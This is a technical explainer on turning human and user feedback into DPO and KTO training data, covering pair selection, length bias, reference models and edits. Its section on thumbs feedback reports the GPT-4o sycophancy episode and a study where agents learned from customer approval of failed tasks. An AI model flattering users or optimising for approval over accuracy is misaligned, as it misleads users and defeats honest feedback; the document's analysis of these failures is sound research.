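When TRL recovers a prompt from the longest common prefix of two plain strings, the prompt can include opening text that the answers share. Suppose answer A begins "Bread goes stale because its starch" and answer C begins "Bread goes stale because it dries". Because the strings are compared character by character, everything up to and including "it" goes into the prompt, and A's remaining text begins with "s starch".

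In the ordinary DPO loss this does little damage. With w for the shared words and A′ for the rest of A,

log p(A | x) = log p(w | x) + log p(A′ | x, w).

The same log p(w | x) appears in C's log-probability, so it cancels in the difference, and the reference model's terms cancel in the same way. The cancellation is exact only if the cut falls between tokens. Here the cut falls inside "its", which may be a single token in the uncut text, so the policy would train on a token sequence it rarely produces.

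The shared words do not cancel in a loss that uses the chosen answer by itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the recovered fields teaches the model to continue from "Bread goes stale because it", but not to write those words after the question. Splitting the pair into separate examples, with the fragment from A labelled True and the one from C labelled False, has the same effect. The next-token term that some projects add to DPO also skips the opening. Keeping the prompt in its own column from the start avoids these problems. If only the joined strings remain, the converter can cut at the assistant marker instead of at the first difference.

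### Answers written for a different prompt

Argilla's DPO function keeps the original prompt for both answers and marks the annotator's new answer as chosen, even if the annotator edited the instruction before answering it. This does little harm in the sponge record, where "Yes" fits both versions of the question.

Suppose instead that an annotator changes the bread question to "How do I keep bread fresh?" and writes "Freeze it." The function would pair the original prompt, "Why does bread go stale?", with this answer as the chosen text and a correct explanation as the rejected text. The loss would then reward answering a different question from the one in the prompt. Smaller edits have subtler effects. If annotators often add "in one sentence" to the instruction, the chosen answers are short but the prompts don't include that request, so the policy learns to give short answers even when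 the prompt doesn't ask for them.

Some mismatches are useful. Many annotators of this dataset removed footnote markers from both the background text and the answer. If the prompt uses the original background, the pair teaches the policy not to copy markers from the prompt, and applications will often supply text that contains them. Edits that only clean up the background are therefore no reason to drop a record.

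OpenAI's sample file has a related fault. The user asks how cold San Francisco is today, the list of tools is empty, and the preferred answer gives a high of 68°F and a low of 57°F. The rejected answer is only that it isn't particularly cold. The example illustrates the format, but training on many pairs like it would reward the model for giving precise figures it has no source for.

### Length

Because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, the same change per token has a larger effect on a longer answer. The chosen answer B has 41 tokens and the rejected answer D has 201, including their end tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05, B's log-ratio is −2.05 and D's is −10.05. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, although this uniform change doesn't reflect which answer is better. When A is chosen over the shorter answer C, the same change raises the loss to 0.854,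 and raising every token's log-probability equally would lower it.

This fits a pattern in the pairs that Razin and colleagues examined. The rejected answer was often longer when their score predicted a large fall in the chosen answer's likelihood, and the chosen answer was often longer when the score predicted a rise. They filter with a length-adjusted score to avoid removing pairs for length alone.

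Length-normalised losses divide each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The equal change of 0.05 then leaves the loss unchanged. SimPO also drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token under the policy alone. These averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. With log-ratios of +2 for A and −3 for C, the normalised difference is 0.066. At β = 0.1 the loss would hardly move from 0.693, whereas β = 10 gives 0.418.

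Normalisation makes each token of C count about twice as much as each token of A, and the loss no longer follows from the penalised reward, which requires the probability of the whole answer. It also can't correct data in which the better answers are also longer. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) builds 500 artificial pairs to teach a customer-service model a friendly tone. In the printed example, the friendly reply has 48 words and the blunt one has 7. Any loss on such pairs would reward length as well as friendliness, so the blunt replies should be about as long as the friendly ones.

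### The reference model and earlier supervised training

DPO measures how the policy changes relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives A a log-probability of −300 and C one of −150, the loss still starts at 0.693, and it falls as soon as the policy raises A's log-probability relative to C's. A policy can therefore have a low loss and still be more likely to write C. Liu and colleagues measured this on UltraFeedback pairs held out from training. The table shows how often the implicit reward and the policy's own probability were higher for the better answer, together with the AlpacaEval 2 score.

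| β | Mistral: score | Reward correct | Policy correct | Tulu 2: score | Reward correct | Policy correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
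| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss levels off. The policy then orders more pairs correctly, but its answers get worse if β is too small, and the best β differs between the two models. The "policy correct" figures probably understate how well the models can tell better answers from worse ones, because a longer answer usually has a lower total probability, even if it is better.

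Recommended values of β vary. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with a value around 1, but its sample job uses 0.1. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the difference between the log-ratios needed for a loss of 0.201 from 15 to 1.5.

The derivation works for any reference model that gives every answer a nonzero probability, but the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy starts. Rafailov and colleagues assume that this model also wrote the answers that people compared. For public datasets, whose answers often come from other models, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the source of the data. OpenAI says that fine-tuning first also means DPO needs smaller updates and training is more stable, but it publishes no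 measurements.

The policy and the reference model should both start from the model after supervised training. Suppose that this training raised A's log-probability by 20 and, because the two answers share some wording, C's by 8, and that the developer then loads the model from before this training as the reference. A's gain over the reference is already 12 larger than C's when DPO begins, so the loss starts at 0.263 and the pair has less than half its normal weight in the first update. No error appears, but the developer can detect the mistake by checking whether the first loss is 0.693.

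A stronger reference model can help, but Liu and colleagues, who tried two, found gains only when the reference resembled the model they were training, for instance in its architecture or pretraining data. In their tests, removing the reference model did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. ORPO, which uses no reference model, had reportedly outperformed DPO, but it lost that advantage once they tuned DPO's β.

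## Choosing which two responses to pair

DPO compares two responses, but a feedback record often has four or more. Binarisation reduces them to one chosen and one rejected response, and the rule that picks the two determines which differences the policy can learn from.

### Five rules for one record

In the bread record, A and B each have a mean rating of 4.33, D has 3.00 and C has 2.33. C2 has no rating, so none of these rules can use it.

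| Rule | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|
| Best against random | A or B over any of the other three |
| Best against worst | A over C, or B over C |
| Score gap of at least 1 | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D |
| Length ratio of at most 1.5 | B over C |
| All pairs except ties | the four pairs with a gap of at least 1, and D over C |

A and B have the same total rating. If a program using best-against-random pairing breaks the tie in favour of A, it picks the rejected response at random from B, C and D, so it rejects B a third of the time. Since A is three times as long as B, training on that pair mainly teaches the policy to write longer answers.

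Pairing the best response with the worst never rejects B, but the tie for best between A and B still matters because A is twice as long as C, while B is shorter than C. If the program always picks the first of the tied responses, their order in the file determines whether the pair favours the longer or the shorter answer.

Requiring a minimum gap removes pairs whose order could easily be due to chance in the ratings. When ratings are averaged, however, rounding error can also remove pairs that meet the minimum. A leads C by exactly 2 points, but floating-point arithmetic gives 13/3 − 7/3 as 1.9999999999999996, so a program that requires a gap of at least 2 drops the pair. Comparing the rating totals, 13 and 7, avoids the problem.

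A length-ratio limit of 1.5 drops the pair A over C, which has a ratio of 2, and keeps B over C, which is exactly at the limit. A program that checks lengths first always finds B over C, but one that first picks the best and worst responses loses the whole prompt whenever the tie goes to A.

Keeping all pairs uses the most data, but it repeats each response several times and includes D over C, a pair that split the annotators. A compromise is to pair one chosen response with each of the others. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists a version of UltraFeedback that does this. For the bread record, this would give three pairs with A as the chosen response, including one with B, which tied with A.

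### UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Notus

The best-known example of pairing the best response with a random one is a version of *UltraFeedback*, whose labels come from GPT-4, not people. To build UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. They also put a randomly chosen principle in each model's system message, so two answers to the same prompt may have followed different instructions.

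GPT-4 then read the four responses to each prompt together and rated each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also read each response separately, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Someone converting the dataset could therefore choose the best response using either the four ratings or the overall score.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO. They chose the highest-scoring response and rejected one of the other three at random. They preferred a random choice to rejecting the lowest-scoring response because it gave more varied pairs and made the task harder for the model. Their paper describes the score as a mean, but according to Argilla, the Zephyr data used the overall score from the critiques. Researchers still train on this version. *When Weak LLMs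 Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses it and reports 61,100 training pairs.

When Argilla sorted the chosen responses by score, it found that some had the maximum of 10 but highly negative critiques. It switched to using the mean of the four separate ratings, which changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. It later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

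The faulty examples can explain only a small part of that change, since 2,000 is about 3% of the prompts. Most of it happened because GPT-4's two kinds of score ranked different responses first. Two unrelated scores would agree on the best of four responses about a quarter of the time, so agreement on half is fairly weak, though ties probably account for some of the disagreement.

Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. The results were nearly the same:

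| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval, % of comparisons won | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |

Notus's lead on AlpacaEval is 0.82 points, less than the 1.03-point uncertainty that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score alone. The test also left little room for improvement, because it counted wins against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that both models beat nine times out of ten. AlpacaEval could easily have failed to detect a difference between the two sets of labels.

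In a more sensitive comparison, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model with the four ratings and another with the overall scores, mixing the same human preference datasets into both. Average accuracy on four sets of human preferences was 71.0% with the four ratings and 69.9% with the overall scores. Three of those sets came from sources that were also in the training mix, and the two models were within a point of each other on them. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy was 65.2% with the four ratings and 62.0% with the overall scores. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate criteria are more precise, or that seeing all four responses together kept GPT-4's standards consistent.

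None of the four ratings measures safety, and *Helpful or Safe?* reports that a safety scorer agreed with the binarised labels less often than chance.

### How far apart the responses should be

A project with a reward model can sample and score as many responses per prompt as its budget allows. The usual method samples five from the policy and pairs the best with the worst. When Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, results for two Llama and two Mistral models fluctuated or declined, even though more samples might be expected to give a better best response and a clearer contrast.

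To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, 84 training runs in all, and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers.

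Pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two standard deviations below it worked best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.18% with this pairing, about 3 points more than when the best response was paired with the worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the score was 34.63%. None of the pairings left a model worse than before DPO.

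Among the pairings whose training loss the researchers tracked, pairing the best answer with the worst had the lowest loss, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. The loss may be low because the worst of 200 answers is often broken in an obvious way, perhaps by repeating itself or switching language. The policy can learn to avoid such text without learning much about what separates a good answer from a mediocre one.

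Sampling 200 responses to find one at the right distance takes a lot of compute, so Xiao and colleagues propose a method that uses less. They take the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. With this method, results generally improved with more samples, although those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200.

The paper describes the worst of five responses as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards follow a normal distribution, as the paper's method assumes, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below it. The rejected response's exact position may therefore matter less than keeping it out of the extreme tail. Extra samples also helped little. The method scored 49.1% with 400 samples, while an earlier team's DPO run had scored 48.2% with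 the usual five.

This problem hardly affects a record with four human-rated responses. The worst of the four is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, so pairing the best response with the worst is still reasonable for the bread record.

### Differences the policy should not learn

The score gap doesn't show how much else differs between two responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the gap by a measure of the total difference. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, their measure is

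(σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 0.5) / (e + u + 1),

where e is the number of token changes needed to turn one text into the other, and u is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means that the responses differ a lot in quality but little in other respects.

Suppose the mean ratings serve as rewards, the bread answers share no wording, and the reference model gives A, B and C log-probabilities of −300, −100 and −150. A and B are both rated 2 points above C, so the numerator is 0.381 for each pair. For A over C, the denominator is 120 + 150 + 1, giving 0.0014. For B over C, it is 60 + 50 + 1, giving 0.0034. The measure therefore ranks the second pair higher, as the length-ratio rule does. But because e and u both tend to grow with length, it also tends to give higher scores to pairs of short responses.

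Huang and Goyal used it to compare common ways of building pairs, with prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model for the scores. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Source of the two responses | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before DPO | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Both from the model being trained | 22.36 | 22.80 |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 15.89 | 24.57 |
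| Both from Mistral-7B | 15.49 | 19.43 |
| One from each, reward model decides | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| One from each, Gemma always chosen | 13.26 | 10.31 |

Pairs from a single model mostly did better than mixed pairs, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Huang and Goyal took the best and worst of five samples for the single-model pairs, but drew only one response from each model for the mixed pairs.

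The last two rows contain the same responses and differ only in their labels. Always choosing the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, requires no judge, but the reward model preferred that answer in only about 70% of the pairs. The disagreements all favour Gemma, so they don't cancel out as random errors might. A model can therefore learn to fit the labels by copying Gemma's style instead of learning what makes an answer better. For example, Gemma's answers had more emojis, and the trained models picked up such habits. On four measures of chat quality, DPO with the fixed labels made the two models worse in six of eight cases.

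Over a larger set of training runs, the measure correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, though it still left most of the variation unexplained. Huang and Goyal also used it to reselect pairs from existing samples and report better results in every setting, including when the pairs had been the best and worst responses from the trained model itself.

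Huang and Goyal's preference for pairs with similar texts is compatible with the warning by Razin and colleagues, which is about answers that are similar in the model's internal states, not in their wording. The pairs of refusals that did harm in Razin and colleagues' work probably also had small reward gaps, so they would score low on Huang and Goyal's measure.

### Good answers or clear contrasts

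Xiao and colleagues found that results improved as the chosen response's reward rose while the rejected response's reward stayed fixed at two standard deviations below the mean. But raising the chosen response's reward also widens the gap between the two. The improvement could therefore come from the chosen response's quality or from its contrast with the rejected one, and the experiments don't settle which matters more.

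Contrast alone is clearly not enough, because pairing the best response with the worst gave the widest gap of all 21 pairings but not the best results. Two very good responses from the same model also made a poor pair, so quality alone isn't enough either. The high-scoring, closely matched UltraFeedback pairs that Lee and colleagues selected did work well, perhaps because the responses came from different models and so differed in ways useful for training.

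For a human-rated record, it seems sensible to require that the chosen response be good in absolute terms and that its mean rating exceed the rejected response's by a moderate gap. A and B meet the first requirement. Choosing D over C meets neither, because D has a mean rating of 3 and the gap is 0.67.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

UltraFeedback's responses are off-policy for most models trained on them, since other models wrote them. The argument for on-policy responses, which the policy writes itself, is that DPO should correct what the policy actually does. Lowering the probability of an answer it would never write has little direct effect on its behaviour. But on-policy responses need new labels, and a weak policy may produce only bad answers to choose from.

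In Huang and Goyal's results, LLaMA-2 did far better with its own responses, but the smaller LLaMA-3.2 did slightly better with Gemma's. Sun, Li and colleagues tested directly whether a model's own responses work better in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025). They ran two rounds of DPO, each using either UltraFeedback's stored responses or new ones from the current policy. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, labelled both kinds. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Zephyr" is the supervised model before its DPO training, and Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters.

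| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| stored | – | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| own | – | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| stored | stored | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| stored | own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| own | stored | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| own | own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from the stored responses in the first round, but its own became much more useful after that. Phi-2 did better with stored responses throughout, though no kind of data helped it much. With 805 test questions, a score near 6% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so most of the differences in Phi-2's column could be due to chance.

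Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A model that rarely produces good answers first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, which its own samples can't provide. Once it often produces good answers, it benefits more from high-quality responses close to its own.

To separate the effect of variety from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's score to only 13.53, about as much as its own responses did and far less than UltraFeedback's did. In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's answers raised the score to 29.32, compared with 23.77 for more UltraFeedback data. Zephyr's own responses raised it further, to 33.28, so on-policy responses may have an advantage beyond their quality.

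A developer can check which stage a model is in before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two stored responses, making four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the developer should use on-policy pairs. For the bread question, two new answers might each be compared with A and C.

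At the start, the policy's responses won 62% of the matches for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The paper defines this score as the stored responses' share of wins, but its conclusions make sense only if it is the policy's share. Across five models, the test correctly predicted the better kind of data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when it won 58% of the matches but then gained more from stored pairs (8.5 points) than from its own (5.5). Several of the correct predictions involve differences of less than a point in small models, so the record is less impressive than it looks.

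The result depends on the stored data as well as the model. The same model could pass the test against mediocre answers and fail it against answers from a stronger model.

Converting files can't turn off-policy records into on-policy ones. If other models wrote A to D, the project has to sample new answers to the bread question from the model being trained and get them rated. People can rarely rate new answers for every round of training, so projects usually use a reward model or a judge. The existing human ratings can still help train it, and the stored pairs can be used for a first round of DPO, which worked well for Zephyr.

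### Rules in recent technical reports

Technical reports for new models now describe combinations of these rules. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes those used for the family of open Japanese models of the same name, and *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes those used for TeleChat2.5, from the Chinese laboratory TeleAI.

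| Choice | LLM-jp-4 | TeleChat2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | four from the model being trained | one from each of several other models, several from TeleChat |
| Chosen response | highest score, above 6 out of 10 | highest score, at least 8 out of 10 |
| Rejected response | lowest score | must come from TeleChat |
| Minimum gap | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum length ratio | 1.5 | none stated |
| Pairs per prompt | one, or two if the lowest score is tied | up to four, picked at random |

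Both projects use a language model to judge responses to open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues require the gap of 2 because these scores are unstable and a smaller gap may not reflect a real difference in quality. For mathematics and code, they check the final answer or run tests instead. LLM-jp-4 scores safety on a separate five-point scale, where the chosen response must score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one.

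The length limit suits LLM-jp-4's version of DPO, which has no length normalisation. The project picks the best and worst responses before checking their lengths, and breaks ties at random. If the bread ratings were doubled to fit its ten-point scale, the project would be equally likely to keep the pair B over C or discard the prompt.

TeleChat2.5 mixes on-policy and off-policy data. The chosen response can come from a stronger model, while the rejected one always shows a mistake that TeleChat made. This could create a shortcut like the one in Huang and Goyal's fixed pairs, because a response from another model can only be chosen, never rejected. Wang and colleagues reduce the risk by preferring TeleChat's own response when it ties for the highest score. They also repeat the process three times, sampling new responses from the latest models each time.

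Minimum scores and gaps also change which prompts remain. A prompt is dropped if all its responses are bad, because none is acceptable as the chosen response, or if all are good, because the gap is too small. This leaves mostly prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, one mathematics source supplied 5,000 pairs when the model reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length. With longer reasoning, the model may have solved more of the problems in all four attempts, or its answers may have exceeded the length ratio more often. Recording which rule removed each prompt would distinguish these explanations.

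## Thumbs, edits and written comments as training data

A preference pair requires at least two responses to the same prompt, but users of a finished product usually see only one. They may click thumbs up or down, correct the text or complain in their next message. Each kind of feedback must be converted into training data differently.

### The KTO loss

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on unpaired labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With r for an answer's log-ratio, as in DPO, and z for the reference point, the loss is

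λ₊[1 − σ(β(r − z))] for a good answer and

λ₋[1 − σ(β(z − r))] for a bad one.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ apply to good and bad examples respectively. Suppose A is labelled good with a log-ratio of 2, C is labelled bad with a log-ratio of −3, z is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. A's loss is then 0.475 and C's is 0.401, down from 0.5 each at the start of training.

The reference point z is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers, which is the same KL divergence that PPO penalises. If training raises r for good answers only by making the policy drift in general, z also rises and the loss hardly falls.

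Sampling answers to measure z would be slow, so the software estimates it from the current batch. It joins each prompt to the next example's answer, so the bread question might be joined to an answer about income tax. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched texts and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate requires at least two examples per batch and shuffled data. If all the labelled answers from the bread record sit on neighbouring rows, the bread question is joined to another of its own answers.

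In KTO, an example has the most influence when r equals z, and less the further r is from z in either direction. If β(r − z) is −5 for an answer labelled good, the label strongly contradicts the policy's probabilities, and the example has less than 3% of the maximum influence. A DPO pair misordered by the same margin has over 99% of the maximum for DPO. KTO therefore fits fewer wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

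For unequal numbers of good and bad examples, n₊ and n₋, they recommend weights that keep

λ₊n₊ / (λ₋n₋)

between 1 and 1.5. With 100 good examples and 1,000 bad ones, λ₋ could be 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. The rule is rough. In one of their own tests on balanced data, raising λ₊ from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 45.4, although both values satisfy the rule.

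### Ten labels from five pairs

The bread record has five pairs without ties, and splitting them gives ten labels. The table compares this with labels based on the ratings.

| Rule | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Split the five pairs | A twice, B twice, D once | C three times, D twice |
| Mean of at least 4 is good | A, B | C, D |
| Mean of at least 3 is good | A, B, D | C |
| At least 4 is good, at most 2.5 is bad | A, B | C |
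| Same limits for each separate rating | A three times, B three times, D once | C twice, D once |

Splitting gives D one label for each answer it was compared with, so the labels don't show how many annotators disliked it. If the record contained only C and D, D's only label would be good, even though its text and ratings would be the same.

With equal weights, KTO's losses for D's one good label and two bad labels add up to 1 + σ(β(r − z)), which keeps falling as D becomes less likely. The good label halves the downward push but doesn't balance it. An ordinary logistic loss would balance the labels, settling where σ(β(r − z)) is one third, the share of good labels.

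Hugging Face defines the label in this format as whether a completion is "preferred or not", which describes a comparison, but KTO uses the label as an absolute judgement. TRL's function for splitting a pair into two rows copies any extra columns to both. If the pair had a column with the chosen answer's score, the rejected answer's row would contain that score too.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the way they split pairs "a naive assumption". For rated data, they suggest using a threshold and giving extreme scores more weight. As with supervised targets, what happens to D depends on the exact threshold, so it seems best to leave a gap in the middle and drop whatever falls into it. Labelling each annotator's rating separately gives a similar result, because D gets one good label and one bad one. With equal weights and the same z, the losses for the two labels always add up to 1, so D has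 no effect on training.

### KTO compared with DPO

In the original comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs for KTO and kept them whole for DPO. The table shows results for the supervised Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Supervised only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
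| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO's advantage was large in mathematics and reasoning and negligible elsewhere. In a separate comparison without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was significant for the smallest and largest. On Pythia models, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

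KTO also outperformed DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. When they used KTO to train a Mistral model on the OpenAssistant dataset with one answer per prompt, the model won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has an uncertainty of almost 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

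These 2024 results show that KTO doesn't need paired data, but all the labels came from datasets of deliberate comparisons. Product users give feedback under quite different conditions.

### What a thumb measures

A thumb comes from the person who asked the question and knows what they wanted. But it rates the whole answer, so it doesn't show which parts were good or bad. It also measures satisfaction more directly than accuracy, since people often ask about things they don't know. A user who believes that bread goes stale only because it dries out may approve of C, and collecting more thumbs from people with the same belief won't correct the label.

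Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a case in which users couldn't see whether a task had succeeded. Small language models worked as customer-service agents, and each night the system fine-tuned them on the attempts that a separate model had accepted based on the customer's reaction. The simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The separate model read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

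The people who click are also not a random sample of readers. Suppose 80 of 100 readers like an answer and 20 dislike it. If 5% of those who like it and 25% of those who dislike it click, the answer gets four thumbs up and five thumbs down, so a majority vote would label it bad. The share of thumbs up would still rank answers to one prompt correctly if these click rates were the same for every answer, but they probably differ, for example between a question about tax and a request for comfort. A missing click isn't a neutral rating, but storing how often people saw an answer helps to estimate how selective the clicks are.

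### The GPT-4o episode

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

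OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added thumbs up and down as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. The update also made other changes, including to the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift.

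The account doesn't claim that thumbs data alone caused the episode, and it reports no test of the update without that data. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI also used thumbs as one of the measures in its trials with a small number of users, and the results looked positive. If training rewards answers that get thumbs up, a test that counts thumbs up is likely to show an improvement whether or not the answers are better. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trials seemed to like it. Keeping thumbs in a separate column from other ratings at least lets a developer change their weight or retrain without them.

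### Three readings of an edit

When a user edits an answer, the record contains the original draft and the edited version, which are C and C2 in the bread record. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use them.

| Reading | Training data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Target | P and C2, for supervised fine-tuning | C2 is close to what the user wants |
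| Preference | P, with C2 chosen and C rejected, for DPO | C2 is better than C |
| Cost | P and C, with the amount changed | more editing means a worse draft |

If the annotator changed 15 of C's 60 tokens, the edited fraction would be 0.25. A reward model could learn to predict this fraction, and reinforcement learning could then minimise it. However, the number of changes may not match their importance. Inserting a missing "not" barely raises the fraction, while a harmless change of tone may affect every sentence. Someone who gives up on a draft and writes their own text elsewhere may leave the draft unedited, which gives a fraction of zero.

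Misra and colleagues analyse the three readings under an assumption about users. For two texts y and y′, let e(y → y′) be the probability that a user edits y into y′. With p* for the ideal policy, they assume that

e(y → y′) / e(y′ → y) = p*(y′ | x) / p*(y | x).

One assumption is that users' edits tend to improve the text, though a user may sometimes make an answer worse. Another is that a single edit produces the best answer with a probability of at least γ.

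Under these assumptions, one round of editing multiplies the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones by at most 1 − γ. If the distance starts at 0.5, it falls to at most 0.1 when γ is 0.8, but may stay as high as 0.45 when γ is 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning copies the edited answers, so more data can't remove their error. DPO can learn from the direction of the edits and doesn't have this limit, but it needs data that cover the relevant answers well. Learning from costs works best when the cost depends on the text in a simple way.

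The usual analysis of DPO assumes that both answers in a pair are independent samples from the reference model. An edited pair doesn't meet this assumption, because the user started from the draft and kept much of it. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model can still hold. With c for the expected editing cost, their assumption about users gives a probability of

σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β)

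that y′ is the preferred text. (The paper prints the result without β, but the preceding equations include it.) This justification depends on users editing as assumed. Edited pairs can also be nearly identical, which may cause DPO to lower the chosen answer's probability.

The experiments covered two of the three readings because the cost-based method was hard to implement. Llama-3.1-8B wrote emails and summaries, and a language model playing the user edited them to match hidden preferences. A "strong" user applied all the preferences in each edit, and a "weak" user applied only some. The next table shows the average amount of editing a strong user then needed to do on 200 new tasks, relative to draft length, so lower is better.

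| Training | Summaries: strong edits | Summaries: weak edits | Emails: strong edits | Emails: weak edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The last row describes a program that tries the three trained models on new tasks and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. It avoided very poor results in all four settings, although it was never the best.

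As the theory predicts, weak edits harmed supervised fine-tuning, though only slightly for emails. On summaries with strong edits, DPO did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat text up to the length limit. The researchers trimmed long repetitions from every method's output, but this instability may still have affected the scores. For an edited record, combining both losses is a reasonable first attempt, but human users may not edit like the simulated ones.

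### Turning comments into revised answers

To turn a comment such as "Too long, and the second sentence is wrong" into training data, the developer has a model revise the original answer accordingly, checks the revision, and trains on it if it passes. Researchers call the supervised version of this method imitation learning from language feedback.

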